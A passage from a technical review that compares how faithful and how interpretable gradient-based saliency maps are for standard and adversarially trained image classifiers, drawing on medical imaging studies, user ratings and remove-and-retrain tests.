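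### How the deletion protocol changes the score

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a medical study from September 2026, shows how much the baseline itself can vary. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted patches in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. In three versions of the test, they filled the deleted patches with extreme black, extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. In the fourth, they used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculations.

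| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce heatmaps by combining a network's late features with their gradients, and gradient attention rollout traces the transformer's attention through its layers. With black patches, all the methods did about as well as a random ranking, with HiResCAM slightly worse. The black value lay far outside the range of any real scan, so deleting almost any patch this way probably disrupted the network's predictions. With attention masking, all the methods were clearly better than random.

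The choice of class also mattered. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps for the three classes instead of using the map for one class, Grad-CAM's score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. When they counted only the first 30 per cent of deletions, gradient attention rollout came out ahead of Grad-CAM, by 0.110 to 0.117. They say the results are also sensitive to patch size and to whether the map follows the predicted class or the true one, but they did not vary either. Whether the map follows the predicted or true class could matter a good deal here, since the network misclassified 43 per cent of the test scans.

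None of their networks was adversarially trained. But if changing how gaps are filled can move a random ranking's score from 0.355 to 0.512 on a single network, a difference of 0.01 or 0.03 between two differently trained networks is weak evidence that one has the more faithful map.

### What people preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each of the three networks supplied one map for each of ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. The order was random, and participants did not know which network had produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Afterwards they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

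| Judgement | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants often called the standard maps too noisy, and the robust ones sharper but incomplete. They strongly preferred the robust maps in a blind comparison, a kind of test that Tsipras and colleagues did not run in 2018. Smoothing changed trust by only 0.06 points, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The test statistics also imply only about 400 ratings per type of network, but 65 people rating 20 images each would have given 1,300.

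Ratings like these cannot establish that a map is faithful, because the participants could not know which parts of the image the networks used. They could judge only whether the map looked like a sensible reason for the network's answer. Guided backpropagation might well have scored highly, since it largely reproduces the input image. People would probably put little trust in a faithful map of a network that relied on the background.

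Participants in this study trusted the robust networks more, even though on both datasets these networks misclassified about twice as many unaltered images as the standard ones. Some distrust of a standard network is reasonable because an attacker can easily fool it, but participants could not have learned this from the maps. Nourelahi and colleagues suggest measuring whether maps help people do a task better. One such test would be to ask participants to predict when a network will make a mistake.

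### Ratings by doctors

Doctors know where a disease shows in an image, so their ratings at least depend on something other than the map itself. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate loss-gradient maps for 100 images from each of three collections, on a scale from 0 (no connection between the map's bright spots and the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous connection).

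| Images | Standard | Robust | Robust, dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Batch normalisation rescales a network's features by their average and spread, and the dual version keeps separate settings for clean and adversarial images. The improvement over the standard networks is large, but even the best average ratings are below 3, the score for a definite partial connection.

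As a control, Han and colleagues trained networks on X-rays with added random noise. One radiologist gave these networks' maps average scores of 1.14 and 1.35, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 2.14 for the adversarially trained network's maps. In Aggarwal and colleagues' transfer tests, training with random noise helped nearly as much as adversarial training with small perturbation budgets, so robust training may improve map ratings and transfer for different reasons.

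The knee scans show how a faithful map could get a low clinical rating. The task was to detect injuries to the anterior cruciate ligament. The maps of the robust network with ordinary batch normalisation often pointed to less specific signs of injury, such as fluid in the joint, and the radiologists rated them low. But a network could detect many injuries from the fluid. If this network did, its maps were faithful, and the low rating reflected a weakness in the network rather than in the maps.

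Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, measured the overlap between gradient maps and surgeons' annotations instead of collecting ratings. They trained only the last layer of one standard and five robust ImageNet networks to detect fractures in X-rays. Surgeons marked 69 X-rays with the points they considered critical for diagnosis. The brightest 5 per cent of pixels in the gradient map covered 10.4 per cent of these points for the standard network and between 17.5 and 33.3 per cent for the robust ones. The same number of pixels chosen at random would cover about 5 per cent.

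Coverage matched robustness less closely among the robust networks, where the network with the highest coverage ranked fourth under attack. The networks also differ in architecture, which may be why the robust ones were more accurate than the standard one even on unaltered X-rays (97.6 to 99.2 per cent, against 93.5). Najafi and colleagues therefore can't attribute the whole difference in coverage to adversarial training.

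An earlier preliminary study, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), also found sharper maps, and some cases where robust maps failed. It suggested that the budget giving the sharpest map might differ from image to image, in which case no single robust network would give the clearest map for every patient.

### Whose decision a map explains

If a hospital uses a standard network for its accuracy and trains a robust copy for clearer maps, those maps describe the robust copy, not the network the hospital uses. The map may even belong to a different answer. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Bhusal and colleagues was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the robust one, so on at least 10.4 per cent of the test images the standard network was right and the robust one wrong. On ImageNette the share was at least 25.5 per cent. Even when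 the two networks agree, they may rely on different features, as Zhang and Zhu's experiments with shuffled and stylised pictures suggest.

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, set out to make use of a robust counterpart in just this way. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a robust network with the same architecture as the one to be explained, here a ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.
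2. Compute the robust network's SmoothGrad maps for the training images.
3. Train the main network on ordinary classification, together with a branch called the explainer, which takes the features of the last convolutional layer and learns to reproduce the robust maps.

The explainer then produces a map in 9 milliseconds without a backward pass, compared with 972 milliseconds for SmoothGrad. Zeng and colleagues tested the maps with remove-and-retrain. The table gives the accuracy of new networks trained on images with the highest-ranked 60 per cent of pixels deleted, so lower accuracy indicates a better map.

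| Source of the ranking | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.68% | 45.49% |
| Standard network, plain gradient | 86.34% | 42.94% |
| Standard network, SmoothGrad | 80.18% | 40.87% |
| Standard network, occlusion | 71.04% | 33.02% |
| Robust network, SmoothGrad | 74.50% | 33.12% |
| Explainer trained on standard maps | 86.68% | 43.27% |
| Explainer trained on robust maps | 67.46% | 29.91% |

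They also used the robust network's map to rank pixels as an explanation of the standard network. This ranking scored better than one from the standard network's own gradient, and they concluded that a robust counterpart gives more faithful explanations of a standard model.

Remove-and-retrain cannot support that conclusion because it uses the original network only to produce the map. A given map therefore gets the same score whichever network it is supposed to explain.

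The explainer has a related weakness, because it learns to predict another network's maps from the main network's features, and nothing in its training ties those maps to the main network's decision. Trained on a different target, it would have produced different maps, as the poor scores of the version trained on standard maps show. Zeng and colleagues point out that the maps change when they randomise the main network's last block, but the explainer takes its input from that block, so randomising it would disrupt almost any map the explainer had learned to produce. The explainer also enlarges its maps from a coarse layer, which makes them smooth, and remove-and-retrain favours smooth maps.

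A more direct test would be to remove the pixels that the robust map ranks highest and measure how the standard network's output changes, without retraining it. Srinivas and Fleuret's deletion test came close to this, and gradients from a penalised network did better in it than the standard network's own gradients. So a map borrowed from another network may sometimes be useful, but it needs to be checked against the network it is meant to explain.

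Training one network to be accurate and produce clear maps would avoid the need to borrow maps from another network. Han and colleagues trained robust networks with dual batch normalisation and found no significant difference in diagnostic performance from the standard networks, though on X-rays from another institution the robust network was slightly worse at recognising some conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Such a network is in effect two classifiers that share most of their weights, so the map has to come from the same normalisation settings as the diagnosis. Nourelahi and colleagues tested AdvProp, which also trains on both clean and adversarial images. Their AdvProp ResNet-50 networks were about 77 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76 per cent for the standard version and 56 per cent for the robust one. Averaged over the attribution methods, the AdvProp maps located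 objects better than the standard network's but less well than the robust network's.

A standard network already in use may not need a robust counterpart if other attribution methods can explain it. In Zeng and colleagues' table, occlusion on the standard network beat the robust network's map on CIFAR-10 and matched it on Tiny ImageNet, although it took nearly two seconds per image. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly improved object localisation only for maps built from input gradients. It made no significant difference for Grad-CAM and similar heatmaps, or for methods that cover parts of the image. They recommend Grad-CAM for both kinds of network. Its heatmaps are coarse, but it takes about 34 milliseconds per image and works on the network that made the decision.
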